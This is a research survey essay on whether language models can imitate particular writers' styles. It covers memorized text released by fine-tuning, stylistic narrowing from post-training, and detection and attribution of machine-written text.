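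Cooper was responding to an earlier version of the paper. The current version reports the lengths of the matches, so the short ones can be set aside. In the Murakami condition, 77% of the covered words belonged to matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% belonged to matches of at least 50. Multiplying 5.6% by the average coverage suggests that the models reproduced roughly 3% of these books in long passages. The share varied widely between books. With GPT-4o, passages of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

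The long passages are hard to explain without memorization, and Cooper accepts them as genuine. The longest in a single output had more than 460 words, whereas GPT-4o before fine-tuning never produced one longer than 26. Fine-tuning must have brought out text the models had already stored, because a summary cannot supply hundreds of words in the right order and a model cannot learn the text of *Coraline* by training on Murakami.

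Fine-tuning also led GPT-4o to reproduce text that nobody had asked for. Of its verbatim passages longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized, often a part with similar content. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write new fiction in an author's style could therefore publish the author's own sentences without knowing it.

### Does fine-tuning teach a style or release it?

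Fine-tuning might teach GPT-4o how Atwood writes, or it might bring out a style the model had already learned but did not use when prompted. In the mixture formula, teaching the style would improve P(w | a, c), the model's predictions of what author a would write next, while bringing it out would leave those predictions unchanged and increase P(a | c), the weight the model puts on that author.

In the interview, Dhillon describes fine-tuning as closer to teaching. With a short prompt, the model has to infer the author's voice from very little text, while a fine-tuned model learns the author's recurring rhythms and word choices from the full body of work.

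Release would more easily explain why a small amount of text is enough. Picking one author out of a million equally likely candidates takes about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The three uses of "upon" that favored Hamilton already provide more than 8 bits. A few books would provide far more than 20, so further books would add nothing, which fits the finding that corpus size had no effect.

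The 20 excerpts in the prompt would be enough to identify the author if the model weighted authors purely by the evidence. But if post-training puts most of the weight on one character whatever the context, as Marks and colleagues propose, a prompt may be unable to shift that weight. Fine-tuning could undo this because it changes the model's parameters.

The experiments on verbatim recall show that fine-tuning can release memorized text in this way. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels brought out about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's did, while the machine-generated stories brought out much less. Liu and colleagues suggest that real novels work better because they were in the models' original training data, so fine-tuning on them reactivates what the models learned then. Cooper suggests that the short matches could also arise because fine-tuning on literary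 prose makes a model better at turning a summary into the kind of wording novels use.

Llama 3.1 provides a more direct test because Meta published the largest version both before and after post-training. The base model's coverage of a test book reached 92%, and it reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words. Coverage fell to 10–25% after post-training. It rose to 50–80% when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained model on Murakami, so post-training had suppressed the memorized text without erasing it.

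The recall experiments make it more plausible that fine-tuning releases styles too, but they do not demonstrate it. Memorized sentences give a model examples of an author's habits, but it could recite them without having learned any general rule that would let it write a new page in the author's style.

Some evidence also suggests that training can teach a style. Stropkay and colleagues' networks began with no knowledge of any author and learned to recognize an author from a few books. Fine-tuning has helped models imitate private individuals, whose messages were probably not in the original training data. GPT-4o already writes fluent English, so it would need to learn only how an author's style differs from ordinary prose.

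EDITORS may show both effects. When the content was assigned, classifiers recognized its imitations of literary authors more often than those of bloggers, even though there were fewer bloggers to choose from. Llama's original training data probably included much more writing by the literary authors than by the bloggers, as the release explanation would require. But novelists also tend to have more distinctive styles, and a book provides more to learn from than a collection of blog posts.

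Tulathimutte's case is equally ambiguous. He has only two books, which gives a model little to learn from during fine-tuning, but the original training data probably also contained less of his work for fine-tuning to bring out. Comparing the 30 authors' win rates with their popularity might help separate the explanations. If fine-tuning mainly brings out styles the model has already learned, readers should prefer the model most often for widely read and quoted authors, whatever the size of the fine-tuning set.

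Two further experiments would test the question more directly. One is to ask a model fine-tuned only on Murakami for a new passage in Atwood's style, and compare it with one from a model fine-tuned on Atwood. If the passages were equally close to Atwood's unseen writing, the model must have learned her style before fine-tuning. The other is to fine-tune a model on a novelist whose first book appeared after the model's original training ended. The model could not have already stored that writer's style, so any success must come from the fine-tuning or from a general ability to adapt to new writers.

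## Base models and chat models compared

Most imitation experiments used chat models, whose failures may come from post-training rather than from what they learned about writers in pretraining. A more direct test compares a base model with the chat model made from it. The companies with the strongest chat models keep the base versions private, so most of these comparisons use smaller open models.

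### Continuing a Reddit conversation

Kang and colleagues, who describe base models with the mixture formula, argue that post-training weakens the link between context and author. They say a chat model still adapts its goals to the conversation but keeps much the same personality, because developers train it to have one consistent voice. Their argument assumes an ideal model trained on unlimited, representative text, so they also tested real pairs of base and chat models.

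Each model wrote the next comment eight times for each of 1,024 Reddit conversations between two people. The base models received the conversation as plain text, ending with the username of the person whose turn it was. The chat models received the same conversation with an instruction to continue as that user.

The first comparison uses perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If a model has learned how people write, its perplexity on real comments should be close to its perplexity on comments it generates.

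| Model | Human comments, base | Human comments, chat | Own comments, base | Own comments, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 36.8 | 17.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 129.9 | 23.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

Post-training made all six models worse at predicting people's comments and made their own comments more predictable. The base models' perplexity was more similar on the two kinds of comments, though it was 22% to 61% higher on their own than on people's. This suggests that their writing was somewhat more erratic than human writing. Part of the gap may instead be because the models had trained on the human comments, which come from a public collection, and so predicted them unusually well.

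Kang and colleagues then measured how much the eight comments for one conversation differed from one another. They used three main measures:

- **Self-BLEU** measures how many of a comment's short word sequences also occur in the other seven. A lower score means more variety.
- **Self-BERTScore** compares words by their meaning in context, so two comments that make the same point in different words still count as similar. Here too, a lower score means more variety.
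- **The Vendi score** estimates how many truly different comments the set contains, so a higher score means more variety.

The Vendi score starts from a table of the similarity between every two comments. Take the eigenvalues λ of that table, a set of numbers that summarize its structure, and scale them to add up to 1. The score is:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ × ln λᵢ)

For two comments with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s) ÷ 2 and (1 − s) ÷ 2. The score is 2 if the comments have nothing in common (s = 0) and 1 if they are identical (s = 1). If s is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. Eight unrelated comments would score 8.

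The last column of the next table gives MAUVE, which compares a model's whole set of comments with the human set. A score of 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. Each cell shows the base model first and the chat model second.

| Model | Self-BLEU | Self-BERTScore | Vendi score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.012 → 0.055 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 6.4 → 4.8 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
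| Mistral Small 24B | 0.015 → 0.079 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 6.2 → 5.1 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.011 → 0.170 | 0.48 → 0.61 | 6.5 → 4.4 | 0.96 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.011 → 0.202 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 6.4 → 4.1 | 0.97 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.009 → 0.295 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 6.5 → 3.5 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.012 → 0.314 | 0.48 → 0.65 | 6.3 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 |

Every chat model's comments were less varied than its base model's on all three measures. The real gap may be larger, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before measuring.

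They treat more variety as better, but all eight comments are supposed to come from one user at one point in one conversation. A good simulation could vary what the user says while keeping the user's habits the same. Without several human replies to the same comment, we can't tell whether a Vendi score of 6.4 is too low, about right or too high.

Another of their experiments suggests why chat models can be poor at impersonating people. In a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened one conversation by asking how the user was, the human and the base model replied that they were well, while the chat model replied immediately with a request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Chat models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for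 base models. If chat models treat a list of someone's writing habits the same way, they will show too many at once. That could be one reason detailed instructions helped so little in the experiments by Zeng and Nini and by Gupta and Ishihara.

### A base model writes and a chat model chooses

Base models sometimes produce text that does not belong in the conversation, and over a long exchange they can lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues propose having a base model write several candidate replies and a chat model pick one. In one version, the chat model first plans the speaker's next move. In another, it takes the first candidate that meets a list of criteria. Either way, the chat model has to return the reply word for word, so it cannot rewrite it in its own style.

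Most of the uniformity came from how the chat model wrote, and much less came from which comments it preferred. In the tandem, where the chat version of Qwen3 14B chose among comments by its own base model, the Vendi score was 5.6 and MAUVE was 0.92. When the chat version both wrote the candidates and chose among them, the scores were 3.1 and 0.73.

According to the paper's abstract, tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity. On Reddit, however, the plain base models did better than the tandems on all three measures of diversity and on MAUVE. The tandem did best in conversations with a practical purpose, such as booking a restaurant, where it came closest to people's usual sequences of requests, answers and thanks.

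### Where post-training removes variety

Researchers suspected early on that the later stages of post-training narrow a model's range. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) had three OpenAI models write 4,374 stories by narrators of different ethnicities, genders and levels of education. The newest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reused the same tropes and names, such as Amara, whichever narrator the prompt described. But all three models had already gone through some post-training, and Hamilton compared the stories' topics rather than their style.

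In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started from a true base model. They followed OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers published a version after each of four successive training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade.

At each stage, the model continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 by writers in guided workshops, and 100 from a self-publishing website. It received 40% to 90% of each story and wrote five continuations, which Li and colleagues compared with the author's ending. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories, based on style embeddings. A distance of 0 means that two collections have the same distribution of styles.

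| Stage | Distance from human style | Variance across stories (human = 1) | Variance among continuations of one opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

Variety across stories fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning, while variety among continuations of the same opening fell mostly during preference optimization. Reinforcement learning changed little. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could still continue one story in several styles, but its style varied much less from one story to the next.

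The drop in variance from 6.03 to 0.84 may overstate the loss of stylistic variety. The base model received only the text of the story, while the later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue, so the prompt changed along with the model. In addition, a base model that continued each author faithfully would have a variance near 1. Some of the base model's text may have stopped resembling a story, in which case supervised fine-tuning removed errors as well as variety. The later drop from 0.84 to 0.49 is better evidence that post-training narrows a model's style, because the prompt format stayed the same.

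The final model's style hardly changed with the kind of fiction it was continuing. The human-written endings differed in style between collections by up to 0.61 on the measure in the table, while the final model's continuations differed by at most 0.01, even though it was given at least 40% of every story. This fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects a single character.

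Li and colleagues also conclude that the final model was further from human writing in its emotional content than the base model, but their figures do not support this. Conflict appeared in about 20% of sentences in the human endings, 47% in the base model's and 7.5% in the final model's. For surprise and curiosity, the figures were 21%, 33% and 13%. The final model was too subdued, but the base model was too dramatic by a wider margin. The same was true of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In those three families, post-training reduced stylistic variety less consistently than in OLMo.

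### Continuing published texts in English and Czech

A benchmark from Charles University in Prague covers a wider range of genres and includes much larger models. For *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) split 500 samples of contemporary British writing, from news to romance novels, into two parts. They gave a model the first 500 words to continue, so that they could compare its text with the remaining 1,500 or so words of the original. They did the same with 676 Czech samples.

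Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, scored the continuations with a method that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in 1988. It counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar and combines them into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. People's style also shifts between the beginning and the end of a text, so the benchmark scales each model's average shift by the variability of the human one:

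score = average of (human ending − model's ending) ÷ standard error of (human ending − human opening)

In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human endings. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the dimension that measures whether a text refers to things explicitly or relies on the reader to know the situation. Nearly all the chat models failed on that dimension. When Llama's chat version continued some very different texts, its continuations scored almost the same on two of the dimensions, as if it had written them all in one style.

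The benchmark wrongly classifies a text-completion version of GPT-3.5 as a base model. OpenAI had already trained that version to follow instructions, according to the paper on the corpora, so the evidence for English comes from two base models. Llama may also have had an unfair advantage, since Liu and colleagues found that its base version can recite long passages of books. But Milička and colleagues inspected the continuations and found none that reproduced the original text exactly.

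Neither base model could write usable Czech. Claude 3 Opus, the best chat model in Czech, shifted the style about as much as the worst models did in English. A base model's ability to follow a writer's style probably depends on how much text in that language it was trained on, just as a chat model's ability to name a writer depends on how much of that person's work is online.

Most models on the benchmark scored about the same at temperatures of 0 and 1, which suggests that the temperature of 0 in Wang and colleagues' experiment with everyday writers was not the main reason the imitations failed. But Biber's dimensions combine many features, so they could miss the loss of one person's favorite words.

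Reinhart and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, published in PNAS in 2025. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they had six models each continue 500 words of human text with 500 words of their own, then counted 66 of Biber's features. A classifier identified whether a human or a particular one of the six models wrote a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The chat models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Milička and colleagues say the study also found base models closer to human writing.

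### Base models writing essays

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, which argues that post-training is not the cause of the typical AI style. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including "delve into", semicolons and bulleted lists, in 1,000 texts by each of 13 models. The result for each feature is a ratio:

ratio = rate in the model's texts ÷ rate in a large collection of human text

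A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the human collection does. The next table gives the average ratio over all features for the four models that Mahapatra tested in both base and chat versions.

| Model | Base | Chat | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

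All four base models overused these features on average, and none of the differences between base and chat versions was statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that the typical AI style appears before post-training and that developers cannot remove it by changing post-training.

Mahapatra's results differ from those of the other studies mainly because the base models had a different task. Kang, Li, Milička and their colleagues gave base models part of a human text and compared the continuation with what the person wrote next. Mahapatra gave them one of 15 essay assignments, such as an analysis of remote work, and compared the output with the average of a collection of all kinds of documents. An essay on remote work should contain "in conclusion" more often than the average web page does. Under the mixture formula, a model that responded correctly to the assignment would have to depart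 from the average.

One proposed cause, which Mahapatra calls context shift, is that the assignments bring out the formal, explanatory part of what the model has learned. Another is that once a text contains a heading or a list, more tend to follow. Both are plausible, but human essays might also have high ratios. Collecting human essays on the same 15 topics would show how much of the excess comes from the genre and how much from the models.

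The statistics also do not rule out an effect of post-training. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and the mean over all four went from 6.9 to 33.3. With so few pairs and such uneven data, a large effect could easily fail to reach significance. A single rare feature can also dominate the average. OLMo's chat version used section headings, which are a matter of formatting more than style, about 2,100 times as often as the human collection did. That feature accounts for more than four fifths of the chat version's average ratio of 104.6.

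A ratio near 1 also doesn't guarantee human-like prose. Mahapatra trained small models with a penalty for overly confident predictions. The model with the strongest penalty used the features at reasonable average rates. Its average ratio was 0.78, closer to 1 than that of any chat model in the study. But it predicted human text very badly, with a perplexity of 787, compared with 48 for a model without the penalty.

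Mahapatra's design still has an advantage over the others, because the base and chat models received the same assignments. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Milička and colleagues, only the chat models received an instruction, so the instruction itself may have changed their style. Milička and colleagues found such an effect in GPT-3.5. When they gave it the long instructions that OpenAI uses to set up ChatGPT, its style became closer to GPT-4o's than to its own style with a short instruction.

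In Mahapatra's study, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as it appeared in the human collection, more than any chat model did. Genre alone can't easily explain this result. Milička and colleagues point out that recent base models may have been trained on text by earlier chat models, whereas davinci-002 predates that problem. If so, ChatGPT is one of the most prolific authors in their training data, and an essay assignment is the sort of prompt that would bring out its voice. A recent base model could then produce the typical AI style on one prompt and a convincing human style on another.

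### Rewriting people's own texts

Chat models also make texts more alike when they only revise them. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific texts, using neutral instructions. All the texts were from before ChatGPT. Their meaning hardly changed, but they became more similar in complexity. The paper, which Nature Asia (2026) lists as published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, reports a 21% to 50% reduction in variance.

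The effect varied with the model and the instruction. Sourati and colleagues give 12 results for two of the instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its grammar, with one result for each combination of model, instruction and type of text. The variance fell in 11 of them, significantly in ten, but rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific texts.

Classifiers were also worse at inferring writers' traits from the rewritten texts than from the originals. Their F1 score, which combines how many cases they find with how often they are right, fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for gender and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group, where guessing would give 0.24. They also overestimated how many of the rewritten texts came from older people and from Democrats. Part of the drop may have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on original texts. Retraining them on rewritten texts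 would show how much information about the writers had been lost.

Nature Asia reports that negative words still indicated a more anxious personality after rewriting, but the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened.

Pronouns are also among the function words that stylometry relies on. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found about half as many pronouns in essays people wrote with a model's help as in essays written alone. Even when making minimal edits, the models reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%, while human revisers typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

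The two studies show that a chat model can pull a text strongly toward its default voice even when the prompt includes the writer's own words. The model changes the writer's habits without being asked to. Neither study tested a base model, so the results don't show what one would do.

### Variety is not fidelity to a person

A model could have the right amount of variety and still imitate everyone badly. For example, a model might continue Hamilton's essays in Madison's style and Madison's in Hamilton's. If there are equally many essays by each man, half of the continuations use "upon" about 3 times per 1,000 words and the other half hardly use it, just like the originals, even though every continuation is in the wrong man's style.

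Most of the measures in these studies would not detect the mistake. The variance across texts would match the human variance exactly. MAUVE compares two collections of texts without matching continuations to writers, so swapping the writers would not change the score. The main score in the Czech and English benchmark averages the differences over all texts. Per 1,000 words, the model would use "upon" 2.83 times too few for Hamilton and 2.83 times too many for Madison, and these differences average to zero. A model that gave both men the same averaged voice, with about 1.6 uses per 1,000 words, would also score zero. Milička and colleagues also plot the individual texts, which can reveal such errors.

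OLMo had a milder version of the same problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the variance across its stories was 0.84 of the human level, much closer than the base model's, but its style was further from that of the human stories than before. Sawant's imitations of bloggers are another example, because they varied with the target but were hard to match to the right blogger.

Judging texts one at a time has the opposite weakness. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which judges compared a GPT model with a real person and took the model for the human about 70% of the time. A perfect simulation would score 50%. A model can score higher by always giving the reply that seems most typically human, which real people do not do, so it would convince the judges even though its replies had almost no variety.

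Of these measures, perplexity on the real next comment comes closest to testing fidelity to one person. A model that predicted Madison's style for Hamilton would have high perplexity on Hamilton's next page. But low perplexity could also come from information about the subject of the conversation. To isolate the person's contribution, one could replace the user's earlier comments with someone else's on the same subject and measure how much the perplexity rises.

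### Authorship verification for base models

None of these comparisons applies authorship verification to a base model's continuation of a particular person's text. Jemama and Kumar did verify continuations of student essays, but their system may have recognized the subject instead of the writer. A better experiment would be inexpensive with open models and could work as follows:

1. Collect several texts on different subjects by each of about 100 people, all written after the models' training data ends. Include some people with a great deal of earlier writing online and some with almost none.
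2. Give a base model and its chat version the opening of one text by each person, as plain text and without instructions. Repeat this with openings of different lengths, from a paragraph to several thousand words, and sample several continuations at a temperature of 1.
3. Also give the chat version the same openings with an instruction to imitate the writer, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of post-training.
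4. Compare each continuation with a text by the same person on another subject, which neither model has seen. Use at least one style embedding and one method that masks content words.
5. Run the same comparison on the person's real continuation and on texts by similar people.

The last step gives human pass rates to compare with the models'. If the base model passed nearly as often as the real writers and the chat version did not, post-training would be the likely cause of the failures in earlier imitation tests. If both models failed even with long openings, the more likely cause would be what they learned in pretraining.

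Comparing the two groups of people would also show where a base model gets its information about a person's style. The model would be drawing on writers in its training data if it succeeded only with people who had published a lot, but inferring an unfamiliar person's style from the text in its prompt if it did equally well with the others.

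## Detecting imitated text

An investigator who suspects that someone used a language model to forge a letter might ask whether a machine wrote it, which model did, or whether the supposed signer wrote it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, since people also sign letters that a chatbot drafted for them.

Detectors can now distinguish ordinary English chatbot prose from human writing almost perfectly. They miss more texts when a model imitates someone, and they miss most of what base models write.

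### Human or machine

Desai and colleagues showed chat models one text at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. The test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a detector trained for this task. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly labeled one (0.01%) as AI-written and Pangram none.

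The errors are too rare to show which of the two is better. A detector that wrongly flags 0.03% of texts in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 9,687 texts. One coauthor works for Pangram, but the result does not favor the company over general-purpose models.

Chat models acquired this ability recently. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of Fable's mistakes were on texts in which a model had written or edited a person's ideas. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words, so it is debatable whether the result is machine prose.

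Pangram rarely flagged human writing as machine-written in other tests. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. But when models had rewritten the abstracts, it labeled between 27% (social sciences) and 45% (health sciences) of them as fully human. It missed about four in five of the abstracts rewritten by one model, Muse-Glimmer.

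Text that a model has edited may be harder to detect than text it has generated, because it differs from human writing in other ways. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with texts that models had generated or edited. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human ones. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than their originals, and lower entropy. Simple measures of style therefore separated edited texts from generated ones much better than from human ones.

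None of these tests involved imitating a particular person. In July 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on imitations of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style. Each model also wrote a passage on the same topic from a plain request. The table shows the percentage of machine passages that each detector missed.

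| Detector | Plain request | All imitations | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 1 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 0 | 18 | 5 | 19 | 29 |

Imitation helped some texts evade detection, but the detectors still caught most of them. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 real passages by the same authors, while Originality.ai flagged 19.

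The difference between genres is harder to explain. Scientific papers follow strict conventions, which may leave less room for a model's or an author's habits. If so, the imitations that went undetected may read like typical scientific prose and not much like the scientist's own writing. Epoch AI recorded only how the detectors classified the texts, so its results don't show whether the undetected imitations were also the most faithful.

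### Naming the model

Detectors of this kind treat all machine text as one class. Desai and colleagues also asked five chat models, without giving them a list of candidates, to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 labs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model asked | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, for texts from eight other labs | Exact model, all texts |
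|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The last two models mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of the text, so their scores for the three big labs partly reflect how often they gave those answers.

The three better models rarely identified the exact source and usually named an older model from the same lab. Opus 5.5 identified the exact model for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. It still recognized the labs behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were released after it, so a lab's style must persist across releases.

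Fable, Opus and Argon gave similar descriptions of the three labs' styles. They associated GPT with aphorisms, hedged claims and open admissions that evidence was missing; Claude with dry wit, charitable accounts of opposing views and quiet endings; and Gemini with strings of adjectives, clichés, and news articles containing invented sources and quotations.

Their explanations also included typography. GPT uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Gemini mixes curly and straight marks, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes. These clues would disappear if someone reformatted the text. Opus's explanations included them less than half as often as the other two models' did, yet Opus named the labs about as accurately as Argon, so typography may not be essential. As with human authors, though, a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer.

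These results seem to conflict with research finding that different models' writing converges. Desai and colleagues cite studies in which models from several labs produced similar stories and arguments, and another that found leading models share a dense style. Shan and colleagues measured some of what models share, and found that across eight open models and five kinds of text, generated texts averaged about one standard deviation above human texts in entropy and two in variety of vocabulary. A simple classifier using 14 style features usually separated them from human texts more than 90% of the time, but only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B.

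The two findings are compatible because models can differ from human writing in the same direction and still differ from one another in smaller habits, as Sawant's two models did when they imitated bloggers. A chat model's default voice therefore seems to combine features shared by most chat models with others specific to its lab.

The 34 models were not asked to imitate a particular person, so the test shows only how recognizable their default styles are. Gupta and Ishihara's classifier is better evidence of whether a model is still recognizable when it imitates someone, because it usually identified which model had written an imitation.

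### Models that learned from other models

Some of the wrong answers suggest how a model can acquire a default voice. Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of another lab's model, a practice called distillation. Fable recognized 93% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6. But Fable, Opus and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by the next version, Kimi K3, to Claude, and did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Zhipu. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude.

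The three models similarly attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Elon Musk has testified that xAI, which makes Grok, partly distilled OpenAI's models. In an advisory, the US government accused Alibaba and MiniMax of distilling GPT-5.

A model might also name Claude or GPT because it doesn't recognize the real source. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the open-model texts that were wrongly attributed to Claude, because the judges' explanations mention few of Claude's distinctive traits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions. All three judges noted the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's, and noted it far less often in texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate stylometric analysis found the same shifts, even after Desai and colleagues removed the dense style that recent models share.

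This is good evidence that a recognizable voice moved from one family of models to another, though it does not prove distillation. If the models learned the voice from Claude's outputs, they picked up an author's style as Stropkay and colleagues' small networks did from Baum's novels, except that the author was another model. A prolific enough source can evidently leave its style in a general model that was also trained on a great deal of other text.

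### What remains after a text is altered

Another way to detect machine text is with style embeddings. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested a detector that compares the style embedding of a suspect text with those of 100 texts known to be machine-written. The embeddings come from networks trained, like LUAR, to tell human writers apart. They work on machine text because a model's writing also clusters by style.

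Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this detector on Reddit comments that models had written and that other programs had then altered in various ways. Its AUC averaged 0.95 across the original and altered texts. Two detectors that rely on how predictable a text is averaged 0.66 and 0.70. To check whether the 100 examples explained the advantage, the researchers gave the same examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style, and it averaged 0.73.

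In one of the alterations, GPT-4o mini was given samples of a particular person's writing and prompted to rewrite machine-written comments in that person's style. The style detector's AUC was still 0.98, so the rewriting had left the machine's style largely intact. This agrees with the poor results of prompted imitation in other experiments, although all the models here were small or old.

A system trained specifically to reproduce individual human styles evaded detection much better. When only one text was available, every detector in the study, including those based on style, could barely distinguish its output from human writing. The fingerprint therefore remains when a model changes its wording without adopting a real person's habits, but it is not a permanent property of machine text.

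### Several texts from one source

Detection accuracy partly recovered when Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over several texts from the same source. Five blog posts were enough to make the specially trained system detectable, but it remained hard to detect even with 50 Reddit comments, the kind of writing it had trained on.

Averaging helps because chance variation cancels out while a consistent difference remains. Suppose that human and machine scores both follow bell curves of the same width, and that the curves' centers are d standard deviations apart. If the scores are independent, averaging N of them gives:

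AUC = Φ(d × √N ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0.2, the AUC is 0.56 for one text, 0.62 for five, 0.84 for 50 and 0.92 for 100. So a difference too small to be useful for one text can become strong evidence over a hundred. In practice, texts from one source share topics and formats, so their scores are not fully independent and the AUC improves less than this.

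Schools, conferences and websites often already have several texts by the same person, but how they combine the detection results affects the false-alarm rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that false-alarm rates rise when researchers count them per applicant instead of per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. With a 1% false-alarm rate per essay and five independent essays, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Averaging the five scores and setting one threshold for the average avoids this increase.

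### Base models and models trained on one author

*When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (Pangram, 2026) argues that even the most advanced model is "a single author making decisions", so detection amounts to identifying an author. Pangram sells a detector and has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument can be tested. If post-training creates the single author, text by base models should be much harder to detect.

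In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that AI-text detectors flagged text from chat models far more often than text from the base models they were made from. They gave both kinds of model the same human-written openings of abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles. They kept only continuations about as long as the human ones, and used another model to remove base-model text that had broken down. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

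Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each continuation appears in a large collection of text from before 2023. For every word, they found the longest sequence starting at that word that also occurs in the collection, and averaged the lengths. In all five genres, the matches were longest for human continuations, shorter for base models and shortest for chat models. Some of the base models' matches may come from memorized text, but the order agrees with the detectors' results.

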